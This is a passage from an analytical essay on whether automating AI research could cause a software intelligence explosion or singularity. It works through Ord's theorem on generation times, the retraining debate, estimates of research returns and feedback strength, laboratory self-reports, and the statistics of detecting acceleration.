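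The investment case adds the assumption that outside inputs stay finite at every date. Without it, an elasticity at or below 1 does not rule out a singularity.

### Feedback that comes in turns

In an equation such as A' = A^1.1, each tiny improvement immediately speeds up the next. In practice, a new system takes time to build before it can help with its successor. The same function f(A) produces very different growth if it is the gain per turn instead of the rate of growth. Adding A² in each turn of fixed length makes A grow doubly exponentially, but A stays finite, whereas under A' = A² it becomes infinite in finite time.

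Ord's main theorem covers turns of varying length. The time that one turn takes is the generation time. When turns follow one another, capability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if

- the generation times add up to a finite total, and
- the gains in capability add up to infinity.

If the times the turns take add up to infinity, only finitely many turns finish before any given date, and finitely many finite gains give a finite capability. If the gains have a finite sum, capability stays bounded however many turns there are. If the times have a finite sum and the gains do not, infinitely many turns finish before a fixed date and capability passes every level.

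Neither condition can make up for a shortfall in the other. Ord compares two loops. In the first, the nth turn takes time 1/n and multiplies capability, A, by 2^A. Capability grows extremely fast, but there is no singularity because the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, is infinite. The second loop does have a singularity, even though its nth turn adds only 1/n to A, because that turn takes time 1/n^1.01 and these times have a finite total.

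The second loop also shows that growth can be undramatic for a long time before a singularity. If the first turn takes a year, capability becomes infinite after about 100.6 years, but the total gain after 99 years is only about 415 times the gain from the first turn.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a more natural example in 1985, which Ord retells. AI systems working as researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. Because they run on computers, the next doubling takes them one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, at which point computing speed is infinite.

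Suppose now that no turn can take less than a month, perhaps because factories need that long to produce anything. The first five turns take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later turn takes one month. After four years, speed has risen 64-fold instead of becoming infinite. After five years it has risen about 262,000-fold, and it keeps rising 4,096-fold every year. This growth would transform the world, but it is exponential and has no singularity.

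Making each turn more productive would not restore the singularity. If each monthly turn squared capability, its doubling time would fall towards zero, because each turn would contain more doublings than the last, but capability would still be finite at every date. This is why Ord insists on measuring generation time, which doubling time can't replace.

### Loops that overlap

In practice, development loops overlap. A laboratory can test a new training method while its next model is training and its engineers improve the software around the current one. Ord defines the nth generation time as the interval between one loop's completion and the next. When loops overlap, that interval can be much shorter than any of the loops.

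For example, thirty teams might start month-long projects on successive days, so that one finishes every day. Each project adds a thirtieth of the capability that existed when it began. Improvements arrive daily, but capability grows by about 77 per cent a month. With a single team running one project at a time, each adding as much capability as existed when it began, capability would double every month. More frequent improvements do not speed up the feedback if each still depends on month-old AI.

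Ord's theorem remains true for intervals between completed turns, but a minimum length for each loop no longer puts a minimum on those intervals. His conclusion about a minimum loop length still holds if we also assume that the total gain within any month is finite whenever capability up to a month earlier was finite. Capability then stays finite through the first month, therefore through the second, and so on. Under this assumption, capability can become infinite in a finite time only if the time before one improvement can help to produce another shrinks towards zero.

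Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, describes a toy model in which each AI researcher writes one paper a month. Better software lets the same chips run more researchers but makes none of them faster. Going from one researcher to two takes two papers, and each later doubling takes 50 per cent more papers than the last. Successive doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on. These times add up to 8 months, at which point the model has infinitely many researchers.

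That calculation assumes that any number of researchers can share the writing of a paper. If each has to write a whole paper alone, and all papers are finished at the end of a month, there are only 128 researchers after 8 months and about 34 million after a year. Growth is still super-exponential, but adding researchers can't produce a singularity unless the work also gets faster without limit.

The same model illustrates how little unbounded growth requires. In the version that Forethought calls a "fizzle", each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, and so 50 per cent more time. The number of researchers still grows without bound, reaching a thousand after about 19 years.

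Loops also differ in length. In Ord's examples, developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, a better training method takes months, and a better scaffold (the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools) takes seconds. A slow loop doesn't prevent a singularity if a faster one can produce unlimited gains by itself. Ord thinks that is unlikely because the fastest loops improve only a small part of the system. An agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffold will probably run out of improvements if the model inside stays the same.

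### Can training times shrink towards zero?

Training a leading model from scratch takes months, which could set a minimum generation time. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms can shorten training. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, developers could use a factor of 3 to finish sooner and the remaining factor of 10 to build a more capable system. They write that if each run is "somewhat faster than the last", training times could eventually approach zero.

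That condition is not enough for a singularity, as three series of training runs show. In each series, the first run takes 60 days and every later run is shorter than the one before.

| Length of successive runs, in days | What happens to the length | Total time for infinitely many runs |
|---|---|---|
| 60, 45, 40, 37.5, ... | never falls below 30 days | infinite |
| 60, 30, 20, 15, ... | approaches zero | infinite |
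| 60, 54, 48.6, 43.7, ... | falls by 10 per cent each time | 600 days |

Only the last series allows a singularity. The run lengths must fall fast enough to have a finite total, so they can't have a minimum above zero. The percentage cut may still shrink from run to run, as it does when the nth run has length 1/n^1.01. Developers would also have to put enough of each gain toward capability itself for it to grow without bound.

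Davidson examined the trade-off in a rough research note for Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). His central estimate is that, once AI does all AI research, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, developers must also halve the training time, which they can do by using one more doubling of efficiency. This raises the total from five doublings to six, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer.

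By this reasoning, retraining can't turn acceleration into deceleration, because it adds only one to the number of software doublings needed for the pace to double, and a finite number stays finite. Retraining makes a larger difference if feedback is very strong. If the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of software, with retraining it takes two doublings.

The note also reports a simple simulation in which retraining causes longer delays. The table gives the number of months from full automation until software becomes infinite in the model.

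| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Davidson attributes the difference to how suddenly automation arrives. The estimate of 20 per cent assumes that developers have been shortening training runs as progress sped up. The simulation starts with fast software progress and long training runs, so developers spend more time waiting at the beginning.

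Neither calculation shows that training time can shrink without limit. The argument about six doublings assumes that developers can keep halving the time a training run takes by splitting it across more chips. Forethought acknowledges that retraining could slow an explosion much more if they can't. The simulation trains the AI continuously and lets every addition help immediately, so it has no minimum generation time that could prevent a singularity. Its infinite endpoint results from that assumption. Its estimates of delay may still be informative about the period before any such minimum matters.

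Developers could also avoid retraining for a while by using methods Eth and Davidson mention, such as better prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model with a short period of further training. These methods might bring very fast progress for some months. A singularity would require them to supply unlimited gains in ever shorter times, and nothing in the argument supports that.

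### Phases of an explosion

Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. If they have a minimum, and each generation raises capability by a fixed percentage, he expects growth to go through four phases.

1. Human researchers drive steady exponential growth.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens the generation time. The growth rate climbs, so growth looks super-exponential.
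3. The generation time reaches its minimum. Growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

If each turn raises capability by 20 per cent and automation cuts the generation time from a year to a month, the growth rate rises from 20 per cent a year to almost ninefold a year and then levels off. In the equation A' = 2A − 1, the growth rate also rises towards a fixed maximum. If each turn added a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, capability would grow linearly once the generation time stopped falling.

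Small gaps in log capability widen only while the growth rate is rising. If generation time depends on capability alone, a small lead again widens in proportion to the growth rate. In this example the growth rate rises twelvefold, so a lead of 0.1 per cent grows to about 1.2 per cent. The lead then stays at that size while capability continues to multiply almost ninefold a year, as long as the ceiling is far away.

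## How strong is the feedback in AI research now?

Published estimates of the feedback in AI research fall on both sides of the threshold for amplification. The most recent, from September 2026, is a little over half the threshold, but changing one disputed input can raise it above the threshold.

### Estimating r from two growth rates

Most of the earlier work estimates r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Economists estimate it by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency doubles every 9 months and the number of researchers doubles every 12, r is 12/9, or about 1.3. Yearly counts of researchers are enough for this calculation when effort grows at a steady rate, because cumulative effort then grows at the same rate.

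The threshold of r = 1 applies once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. To double efficiency, the AI researchers then have to multiply all the work done so far by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. Each doubling also lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2

which is below 1 exactly when r is above 1.

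In Forethought's report of March 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give an example in which the first doubling of efficiency takes a month. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency still rises about thirtyfold within a year. If r is 3, those four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If AI researchers get in each other's way, the doublings speed up or slow down less sharply, but the threshold between speeding up and slowing down stays at r = 1.

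The data behind r come from human researchers and measure how quickly software research gets harder, not how much current AI helps with it. An r of 1.4 would therefore mean that progress would accelerate if AI took over all the research while r was still at that value. It would not mean that AI progress sustains its own acceleration today.

### Forethought's estimates

Eth and Davidson take most of their figures from an analysis by Epoch AI.

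| Field | Central estimate of r | Relevance to today's AI |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | Uses deep learning, the basis of current AI |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | Uses deep learning, but the figure is for savings in data, not in computing |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Older methods without deep learning |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1.1 | Mostly without deep learning |
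| Boolean satisfiability (solving logical formulas) | 3.5 | Mostly without deep learning |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | Very rough |

They give most weight to image recognition. Epoch AI measured research effort there by counting the researchers who published papers on both computer vision and deep learning, and it estimated r at between 0.8 (5th percentile) and 2.4 (95th percentile). This estimate uses the efficiency of training a system, but the number of AI researchers that a set of chips can run depends on the efficiency of running one. The two have improved at similar rates in image recognition, where OpenAI found that training efficiency doubled every 16 months and running efficiency every 15.

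Eth and Davidson's estimate for algorithms in general compares a median efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year on problems with large datasets to growth of about 7 per cent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. They call the assumptions behind this estimate questionable.

Eth and Davidson then raise their estimate of r, up to doubling it, because improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning and scaffolds, combine with better training algorithms. Anthropic has informally estimated that each of these two kinds of improvement multiplies effective computing power by about three a year. Eth and Davidson plausibly double r again to account for capability gains that measures of efficiency miss. Their best guess is that r is about 1 to 4.

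Together these adjustments could quadruple r, a larger change than the full width of Epoch AI's range for image recognition. Neither adjustment is based on data about research effort. The adjustment for work after training is correct only if effort on that work has grown no faster than effort on training algorithms. If it grew faster, the extra gains came partly from extra effort, and r should rise by less.

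Eth and Davidson also adjust their estimate downward, because all the data come from years when growing computing power let researchers run more and larger experiments. Each increase in scale may also have opened up easy improvements that would not appear on fixed hardware. On the other hand, more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and OpenAI could predict some properties of GPT-4 from runs with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Eth and Davidson settle on about 0.5 to 2 for fixed hardware. The halving is a judgement rather than a calculation, and the resulting range includes the threshold.

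### A larger allowance for computing power

Ho and Whitfill argue in the Epoch AI post *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that the existing estimates rest on weak data and on a model extrapolated far beyond its evidence.

Their own estimate for language models measures effort by the number of papers on both natural language processing and deep learning. The central value of r was above 1, as it was for image recognition and reinforcement learning, but with very large uncertainty. This count leaves out ideas from neighbouring fields. For example, many language models use residual connections, which carry information past a layer of the network unchanged, and the idea owes much to computer vision research.

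They therefore also tried a measure based on one company, OpenAI, from 2022 to 2025. Its spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models grew about threefold. In continuous rates these are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. Ho and Whitfill give computing power two thirds of the weight in research effort, so effort grew at

0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

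and r works out at 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96. This measure leaves out academic research, on which OpenAI also draws. Staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly in universities, so including them would lower the growth of effort and raise r.

An r of 0.96 still assumes that computing power grows along with labour. If the number of chips is fixed, doubling the AI workforce no longer doubles research effort. As a baseline, Ho and Whitfill suppose that

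research effort = compute^(2/3) × labour^(1/3)

Doubling labour alone then raises effort by only 26 per cent, which is a third of a doubling on a log scale, so r falls to a third of its value. The OpenAI figure falls to 0.32 and the central estimate for image recognition to 0.47. Even the top of Epoch AI's range for image recognition, 2.4, falls to 0.8. An estimate would have to start above 3 to stay above the threshold, and Ho and Whitfill report that none of theirs is that high.

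The weight of two thirds comes from computing power's share of laboratory spending, which they guess to be between 59 and 75 per cent. That share equals computing power's weight in research only if laboratories buy the most productive mix of chips and people. Eth and Davidson halve r, which amounts to a weight of one half, so the two pairs of authors disagree more about the size of the weight than about the principle.

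Errors in the measure of output also matter. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for software efficiency, so they had to assume steady progress. They suspect that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped it up. Some earlier estimates put the exponent on research effort (p in Jones's equation) above 1, which would mean that researchers become more productive as their number grows. Ho and Whitfill call this unrealistic, but they hope that r, which combines both exponents, is more reliable than either.

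Ho and Whitfill recommend experiments instead of more statistical analysis of the same data. One is to give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much they discover. Another is to test whether algorithms found in small training runs still work in large ones. They concede that a test at the largest scale needs as much computing power as training a leading model, so few organisations could carry one out.

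### Can AI labour replace chips?

The formula with exponents of two thirds and one third builds in an assumption about how easily labour can replace computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this ease, called the elasticity of substitution, from the behaviour of AI laboratories. It is the percentage by which a laboratory raises its computing power per researcher when researchers become one per cent more expensive relative to computing power.

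In their model, AI can do everything that human researchers do, and computing power is fixed. Whether growth becomes explosive depends on the elasticity:

- **Above 1**, labour can make up for the fixed number of chips. Growth is explosive if p + d is above 1, which is the same as r above 1.
- **At exactly 1**, only labour's share of p counts. This is the case that Ho and Whitfill use as a baseline.
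- **Below 1**, research effort has a ceiling however much AI labour there is. Growth is explosive only if d is above 1, so that even a constant human staff would make ever faster progress. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

For example, with an elasticity of 0.5 and equal initial weights, unlimited labour could at most double research effort, so the value of r would make little difference in the long run.

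Whitfill and Wu assembled 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one laboratory in one year. They assumed that each laboratory chose the cheapest mix of people and research computing for its purposes, and compared that mix with the ratio of wages to the price of computing power.

Over the period, computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers, and laboratories used far more of it per researcher. In the simpler version of the model, the estimated elasticity of substitution between the two is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so halving the relative price of computing power goes with a sixfold rise in its use per researcher. This implies that computing power and researchers are good substitutes.

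In the other version, researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. Those models grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though chips became cheaper. Laboratories kept paying for the experiments instead of replacing them with more staff, which suggests that the experiments were indispensable. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

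So the same data support opposite conclusions, depending on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu note one argument against the simpler version. If it had been complete, adding the size of training runs to it should not have changed the result.

That argument is weaker than it looks because they had no figures for research compute. They assumed it was one third of training compute for every laboratory in every year, based on a press report that OpenAI spent in that ratio in 2024. With a constant ratio, the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run never changes. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation they fitted, so it is not surprising that the second version accounts for 98 per cent of the variation. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed over time.

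The result for the simpler version is also uncertain. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but by their own condition a value below 1 puts a ceiling on research effort. The standard error is 0.10, so the estimate is still compatible with 1. The other checks on this version gave values between 1.5 and 2.8.

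### Calibrating the loop with today's AI

Estimates of r concern a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead try to calibrate the loop as it runs now, with people still doing much of the work. They rearrange their condition for self-sustaining acceleration into a product of three terms:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

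The left side equals the reproduction number R.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use threefold annual growth for both, so the return is 1.

They estimate how capability responds to algorithmic efficiency using the Epoch Capabilities Index, their log scale of capability. Across models, the index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, or 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, so they use 6.5 for both. They consider this the best measured of the terms, but evidence that algorithmic progress favours large scales casts doubt on the assumption.

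The remaining term is the percentage rise in research effort from one more point on the index. With the other two terms at 1 and 6.5, it has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research more than about 15 per cent more productive.

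No study has measured that quantity, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a survey that Anthropic published with a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, its staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded.

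This puts R at about 0.56. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, AI would have had to make research almost twelve times as productive. An R of 0.56 is still substantial. By the rule for recurring gains, it makes the lasting effect of a steady push about 2.3 times as large as it would be without feedback.

### How much the two figures can bear

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up, and a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the 16 points would put R at 0.28.

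Even an accurate figure for staff productivity would overstate the gain in research effort, because labour is only one input. Ho and Whitfill give labour a weight of one third. At that weight, making researchers four times as productive raises research effort by about 59 per cent, and R drops to 0.19.

An average over 16 points may also hide a recent rise in R. If the productivity gain grew from twofold to fourfold over just the last four points, R over those points would be 1.13, although the average over all 16 would still be 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to strengthen as models improve, and point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

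The 15 per cent threshold is no more certain than the 9 per cent figure. It depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and Cunningham and colleagues list several widely differing estimates of that rate. The next table shows what each estimate would imply if research effort still grew threefold a year. The last three columns are calculated here from their formula.

| Estimate of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per point | R with a fourfold gain over 16 points |
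|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small scale) | 0.37 | 42% | 0.21 |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest scale) | 0.83 | 18% | 0.47 |
| 3-fold (pretraining, the value they use) | 1.00 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 1.14 | 13% | 0.64 |
| 10-fold (all stages of development) | 2.10 | 7% | 1.18 |

Ho's tenfold estimate, published in February 2026, also counts improvements made after pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns from a large body of text. This estimate would put the loop above the threshold of R = 1. But research effort has probably grown faster too, because laboratories now run many more AI systems as researchers. If effort grew more than about 3.7-fold a year, R would be below 1 even with tenfold growth in efficiency.

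Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the missing term without surveys. They treat one point on the index as equivalent to running more copies of the same AI, and older research by Epoch AI implies roughly 15 to 30 per cent more copies per point. They multiply this figure by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers to get the effect on research effort. A 15 per cent effect would therefore require about half the budget at the upper value, while even the whole budget would not quite be enough at the lower value.

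Laboratories do not publish that share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The share must therefore have started at 1 per cent or less, which would put R at no more than about 0.02. This method suggests the feedback through AI coding was very weak at the beginning of 2026 and has strengthened quickly since. The estimate is only as reliable as the exchange rate between capability and copies, which combines two studies of different tasks and older models.

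In their note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They do not think the evidence for any particular bottleneck is overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Still, the calibration is the only estimate here that relates a gain in research productivity to a gain in AI capability, which any measure of today's feedback must do.

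### What laboratories report about themselves

AI companies have begun to publish figures on AI's role in their own research. They choose what to measure and publish, and outsiders can rarely check the results.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark (June 2026), is the fullest such account. Drawing on it, Cunningham and colleagues report that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Lines of code are an intermediate product, so discoveries need not have risen as much.

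The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has found human review of code to be the constraint now. The company compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the part of a process nobody has sped up limits the gain for the whole. If writing code took 40 per cent of research time, making it instantaneous would speed up research by a factor of only 1.7. A review queue also lowers Burtsev's closure, so the share of code written by AI can rise while the feedback barely strengthens.

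Anthropic also compared Claude with its human researchers in choosing what to do next in AI research. Claude models from 2025 did better than the human half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. This comes closer to measuring feedback because it compares successive models on a task that matters for building the next one. Calculating R from this result would require knowing how much faster research goes when the AI chooses better than the human 64 per cent of the time instead of 50.

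Benchmark results are similarly mixed. Anthropic reports that AI systems could reproduce the results of published research about 20 per cent of the time in 2024, on a test called CORE-Bench, and had saturated the test fifteen months later. Cunningham and colleagues note that in recent documents from laboratories, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging.

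| Reported result | What it measures | What is missing for an estimate of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent of code written by Claude | Automation of one task | Effect on the pace of research |
| Eightfold rise in code merged per engineer | Speed of one task | Effect on the pace of research |
| Fourfold gain in staff productivity | Size of AI's help at one time | How the help changes with capability |
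| 64 per cent of research choices, up from 50 | Improvement between models | Value of better choices for research |
| Hundredfold rise in the share of computing for AI coding | Spending on AI labour | The share itself, and what it produces |

Forecasts don't fill these gaps, since they are opinions about future speed or automation. In a pilot study METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective computing power would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 per cent. Extra investment could cause that without any feedback from AI. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028. That would be full automation, but R could still be below 1 if each successor were harder to improve than the last.

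### A steady trend in capability

If feedback had already taken AI past the threshold, overall progress should be speeding up. Epoch AI finds that since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen linearly, by 14 points a year. Non-reasoning models have improved by 6 points a year. The difference may reflect a better method, so it isn't by itself a sign of feedback.

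Over the same period, laboratories added staff and chips fast enough to accelerate progress if nothing had held it back. When outside effort is growing, log capability in the model without a delay can rise at a constant rate only if R is below 1. The straight-line trend is therefore consistent with the calibration, though a single trend is limited evidence.

The index isn't precise enough to rule out a slight acceleration. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, runs from 133 to 138. The best score takes about four months to rise by those five points, so a modest acceleration could take a year or more to detect.

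Much of the 14 points a year may also come from larger training runs rather than AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute since 2010. If that growth continued after 2024, for which data are scarce, their slope of 6.5 implies that larger training runs added 9 to 10.5 points a year. Better algorithms would then account for only 3.5 to 5 points, which corresponds to efficiency growing 1.7- to 2.2-fold a year instead of threefold. With the fourfold gain in productivity unchanged, R would be about 0.28 to 0.39.

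## Can measurements taken today show whether growth will stay bounded?

Ord concludes that even an exact value of R for today's AI research wouldn't show whether capability has a ceiling. His condition for a singularity depends on how fast capability would grow at every level still ahead, but measurements cover only the levels AI has already reached. Without strong assumptions about the form of the growth law, he finds, they can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out. The same is true of unbounded growth.

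### Two models with the same past

Suppose that capability, A, starts at 1 and grows at the rate A' = A^1.2 until it reaches 100. In an uncapped model, it keeps following this rule. In a capped model, the growth rate is the same at A = 100 but then falls linearly with A, reaching zero at A = 200.

| Time | Capability, uncapped | Capability, capped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 12.9 | 12.9 |
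| 3 | 98 | 98 |
| 4 | 3,125 | 192 |
| 4.5 | 100,000 | 198 |
| 5 | infinite | 199 |

Up to A = 100, the models give the same capability, growth rate and elasticity, so more precise measurements would not distinguish them. Someone who thought the models equally likely at the start should still think so at time 3.

The usual workaround is to assume a functional form. If the speed of progress were always a fixed power of A, measuring the exponent over any range would determine how growth continues. But a power law never levels off, so assuming one rules out a ceiling before any measurement is made.

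Ord still counts an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some evidence against. Measurements can also rule out particular growth laws. In one of his examples, monthly growth rises from 10 per cent to 20 and then 30. Under a power law with a singularity, the reciprocal of the growth rate falls linearly over time. The reciprocals of 10 and 20 per cent are 10 and 5, so under that law growth would have become infinite by the third month, which the observed 30 per cent contradicts. If growth kept rising by ten points a month, A would grow roughly as exp(0.05t²), which is super-exponential but finite at every date. Growth could still switch to a different law later and reach a singularity.

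Near a threshold, small errors matter a great deal. If capability starts at 1, A' = A^1.05 gives 8.2 after 2 units of time, and A' = A^0.95 gives 6.7. A rough measure of capability might not distinguish these values. At time 20, capability is infinite under the higher exponent and about a million under the lower one.

Physical limits are better evidence for a ceiling than any growth curve. Ord points out that our solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and that expansion beyond it would be slow, with resources growing only as the cube of time. Resources therefore could not grow exponentially for long, but this doesn't rule out growth without limit. It also doesn't show how much capability one star could support, and a ceiling so far above current levels has no visible effect on today's data.

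### The population forecast for November 2026

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two millennia of world population data. Their curve became infinite on 13 November 2026. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), written a month before that date, cites this extrapolation and notes that the population is still finite.

On such a hyperbola, population doubles each time the time left before the singularity halves. Starting from about three billion people in 1960, it would have reached six billion in 1993 and twelve billion in 2010. The actual figures were about 5.6 billion and 7 billion, so the forecast was fairly accurate for three decades and then failed badly. A month before the singularity, the curve reaches more than two trillion, compared with an actual population of a little over eight billion.

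The growth rate shows the failure much earlier. Under the hyperbola, it would have kept rising, from 1.5 per cent a year in 1960 to 3 per cent in 1993. Instead, it peaked at about 2 per cent in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 per cent.

The fit had a plausible mechanism behind it. Ord describes a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer in which larger populations produce more ideas and better technology feeds more people, so population and productivity both grow hyperbolically. But as countries became richer and more women went to school and gained access to contraception, families had fewer children. Technology kept improving, but it no longer made the population grow faster, so the feedback loop broke.

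World population totals up to 1960 showed little sign of this, but birth rates in the richer countries had already fallen a long way. Someone who had examined each link in the loop separately would have had a reason to doubt the curve that was not visible in the total.

### When improvements arrive at random

Li and colleagues ask what could be known if a power law did hold for AI. In their model, improvements, called ideas, arrive at random. Each idea multiplies capability A by the same factor, and ideas arrive at an average rate proportional to A^0.39, so the total elasticity E is 1.39. They take the exponent, only as an illustration, from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a Cambridge working paper of September 2026 whose central estimate of r is about 1.39.

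Within this model, chance changes the date of the singularity but not whether there is one, and the threshold stays at r = 1.

How much the date of the singularity varies depends on how much each idea raises capability, and no data exist on this. Li and colleagues start every version of their model at the same pace, which would double capability every 4.5 months if it stayed constant. If each idea raises capability by 1 per cent, about 15 arrive per month at first, whereas if each raises it tenfold, the first takes 15 months on average to arrive. Without randomness, the singularity would come after 16.7 months.

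| Gain from each idea | Average date, in months | Range containing 90 per cent of outcomes | Chance of a singularity within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | practically zero |
| 10 per cent | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7 per cent |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14 per cent |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20 per cent |

If there are a few large ideas rather than many small ones, luck doesn't average out, and the date depends heavily on how long the first one or two take to arrive.

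The relative uncertainty also doesn't shrink as the singularity approaches. After each idea the process starts again in the same form, only faster, so the remaining time always has the same distribution when measured in current expected doubling times. If each idea doubles capability, the remaining time averages 4.2 current doubling times, and 90 per cent of outcomes lie between 2.1 and 7.1. To have a 95 per cent chance of being ready in time, a safety measure that takes a year to put in place has to begin while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. In the example the expected doubling time is only 4.5 months at the start, so a measure begun then would already be too late to have that chance.

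Uncertainty about r widens the range of possible dates further. The working paper reports one estimate with a 90 per cent range from 0.73 to 2.09. Li and colleagues fit a distribution to that range, which gives a 74 per cent probability that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait is 17 months, with a 15 per cent chance of waiting more than five years and a 7 per cent chance of more than ten. The average wait is infinite, because values of r just above 1 lead to very long waits. Better measurements of r would reduce this uncertainty, but not the uncertainty that comes from luck.

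### How early could someone detect acceleration?

Li and colleagues then consider an observer who has to tell steady exponential growth, where ideas arrive at a constant average rate, from acceleration, where every idea raises the rate by a known percentage. To make the task as easy as they can, they assume that the observer sees every idea as it arrives, knows the starting rate, and knows that any acceleration began with the first idea. The observer decides once, after a fixed number of ideas.

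Let l be the rise in the logarithm of the arrival rate from one idea. If the observer may be wrong at most 5 per cent of the time in either case, and l is small, the number of ideas needed is approximately

3.19 × l^(−2/3)

After n ideas, the two arrival rates differ by about n × l on the log scale. The evidence from each waiting time grows with the square of that difference, so the total evidence grows as l² × n³. If l is eight times smaller, the observer needs only four times as many ideas for the same evidence. Ideas of that size also arrive about eight times as often, so the observer can decide sooner.

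| Gain from each idea | Ideas needed | Average time to the decision, in months | Average time then left before the singularity, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10 per cent | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

If progress consists of small ideas, the observer can recognise acceleration before capability has risen fourfold, while most of the time is still left. If each idea doubles capability, the observer can recognise it only after a 512-fold rise.

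Real observers would need longer. Li and colleagues expect, but have not proved, that an observer who doesn't know the starting rate would need about 60 per cent more ideas. If the observer doesn't know how strong the acceleration might be, no fixed number of ideas is enough for every case, because a weak enough acceleration will look like steady growth.

It is also hard to say what counts as an idea. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model, and a day later the maintainers withdrew three because of a sign error. The number of manuscripts doesn't measure how many results are sound, or how many speed up AI research.

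Even a perfect detector of acceleration would not show whether growth will stay bounded, because both of the observer's hypotheses, including steady exponential growth, describe growth without a ceiling. Li and colleagues acknowledge that physical limits must eventually push r below 1, and that their singularity is a property of the idealised power law.

### Delays and later decisions

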